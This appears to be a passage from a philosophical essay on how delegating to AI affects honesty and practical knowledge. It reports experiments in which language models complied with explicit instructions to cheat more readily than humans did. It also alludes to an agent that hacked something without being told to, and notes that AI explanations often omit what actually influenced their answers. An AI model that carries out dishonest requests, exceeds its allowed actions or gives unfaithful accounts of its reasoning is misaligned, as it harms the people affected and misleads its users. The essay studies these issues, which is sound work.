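Delegating to a machine can also change how people behave. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report the results of die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and instructed it by writing a rule for each number, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit.

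About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they wrote rules for the machine and only 12 to 16 per cent when they set it a goal. Choosing examples for the machine also led to more cheating than writing rules did. The pattern was the same whether participants had to use the machine or could choose to. Neuroscience News' *When Machines Become Our Moral Loophole* reports that the whole project included 13 experiments with over 8,000 people.

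A participant who cheats by giving the machine a rule has to write something like "if the die shows 2, report 6", but one who gives it a goal only has to move a slider towards profit and never has to describe the lie. Anscombe's pumper did something similar when he told himself that he was only earning his wages. If the participant knows that the machine can raise profits only by misreporting the rolls, the lie is still hers even though she left it out of her instructions.

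Köbis and colleagues also had people give written instructions to human helpers and to language models. The models were far more likely than the humans to comply when told to cheat completely. Warnings against cheating reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often, but that wouldn't necessarily solve the problem with goals, because someone who asks only for the highest profit hasn't given the model a dishonest instruction to refuse. Similarly, the man who wanted to get into the fitness class didn't tell his agent to hack anything.

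In the slider experiment, people could easily work out what the machine would do, but with other machines they often can't. Zhang and Varshney argue in *Conceptualizing Agency* that people who use opaque AI systems lose some of the practical knowledge that Anscombe thought intentional action requires. Their example is a man who draws a robot and has an AI tool add the arm. If we ask why he shaded the arm that way, he can only answer that the tool did it that way. Seeing the tool's code might not help him, because a description of its calculations wouldn't give him a reason he could recognise as his own.

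People also lose track of details when they work with other people. A sailor may haul on a rope without knowing the captain's plan. Zhang and Varshney think he still acts intentionally, because he can defer to the captain, who knows why the rope needs hauling. They think we can't defer to an AI system in this way, because acting together requires each side to be aware of the other as a conscious partner who can give and take reasons.

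That condition may be too strict. If the captain dies and the crew follow the orders he left, the sailor can still explain what he is doing by pointing to the plan, though nobody is there to discuss it with him. He needs an explanation he can rely on. Even if consciousness isn't necessary, AI systems may fail to provide one, since their explanations often leave out considerations that influenced their answers. Human colleagues invent reasons too, but we have had longer to learn when to trust them.

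Delegation also doesn't remove all of Ana's practical knowledge. Like the man making carbon copies, she knows what she is doing under some description, such as "getting a ticket to Lyon". She doesn't know that she is buying a ticket she can't return, but she might not know this with a human travel agent either. How much she knows depends partly on what the assistant shows her before it pays. If it displays the fare conditions, she can buy the ticket knowingly or reject it, but if it displays only a price and an "Approve" button, she can authorise the purchase without learning that she can't return the ticket.
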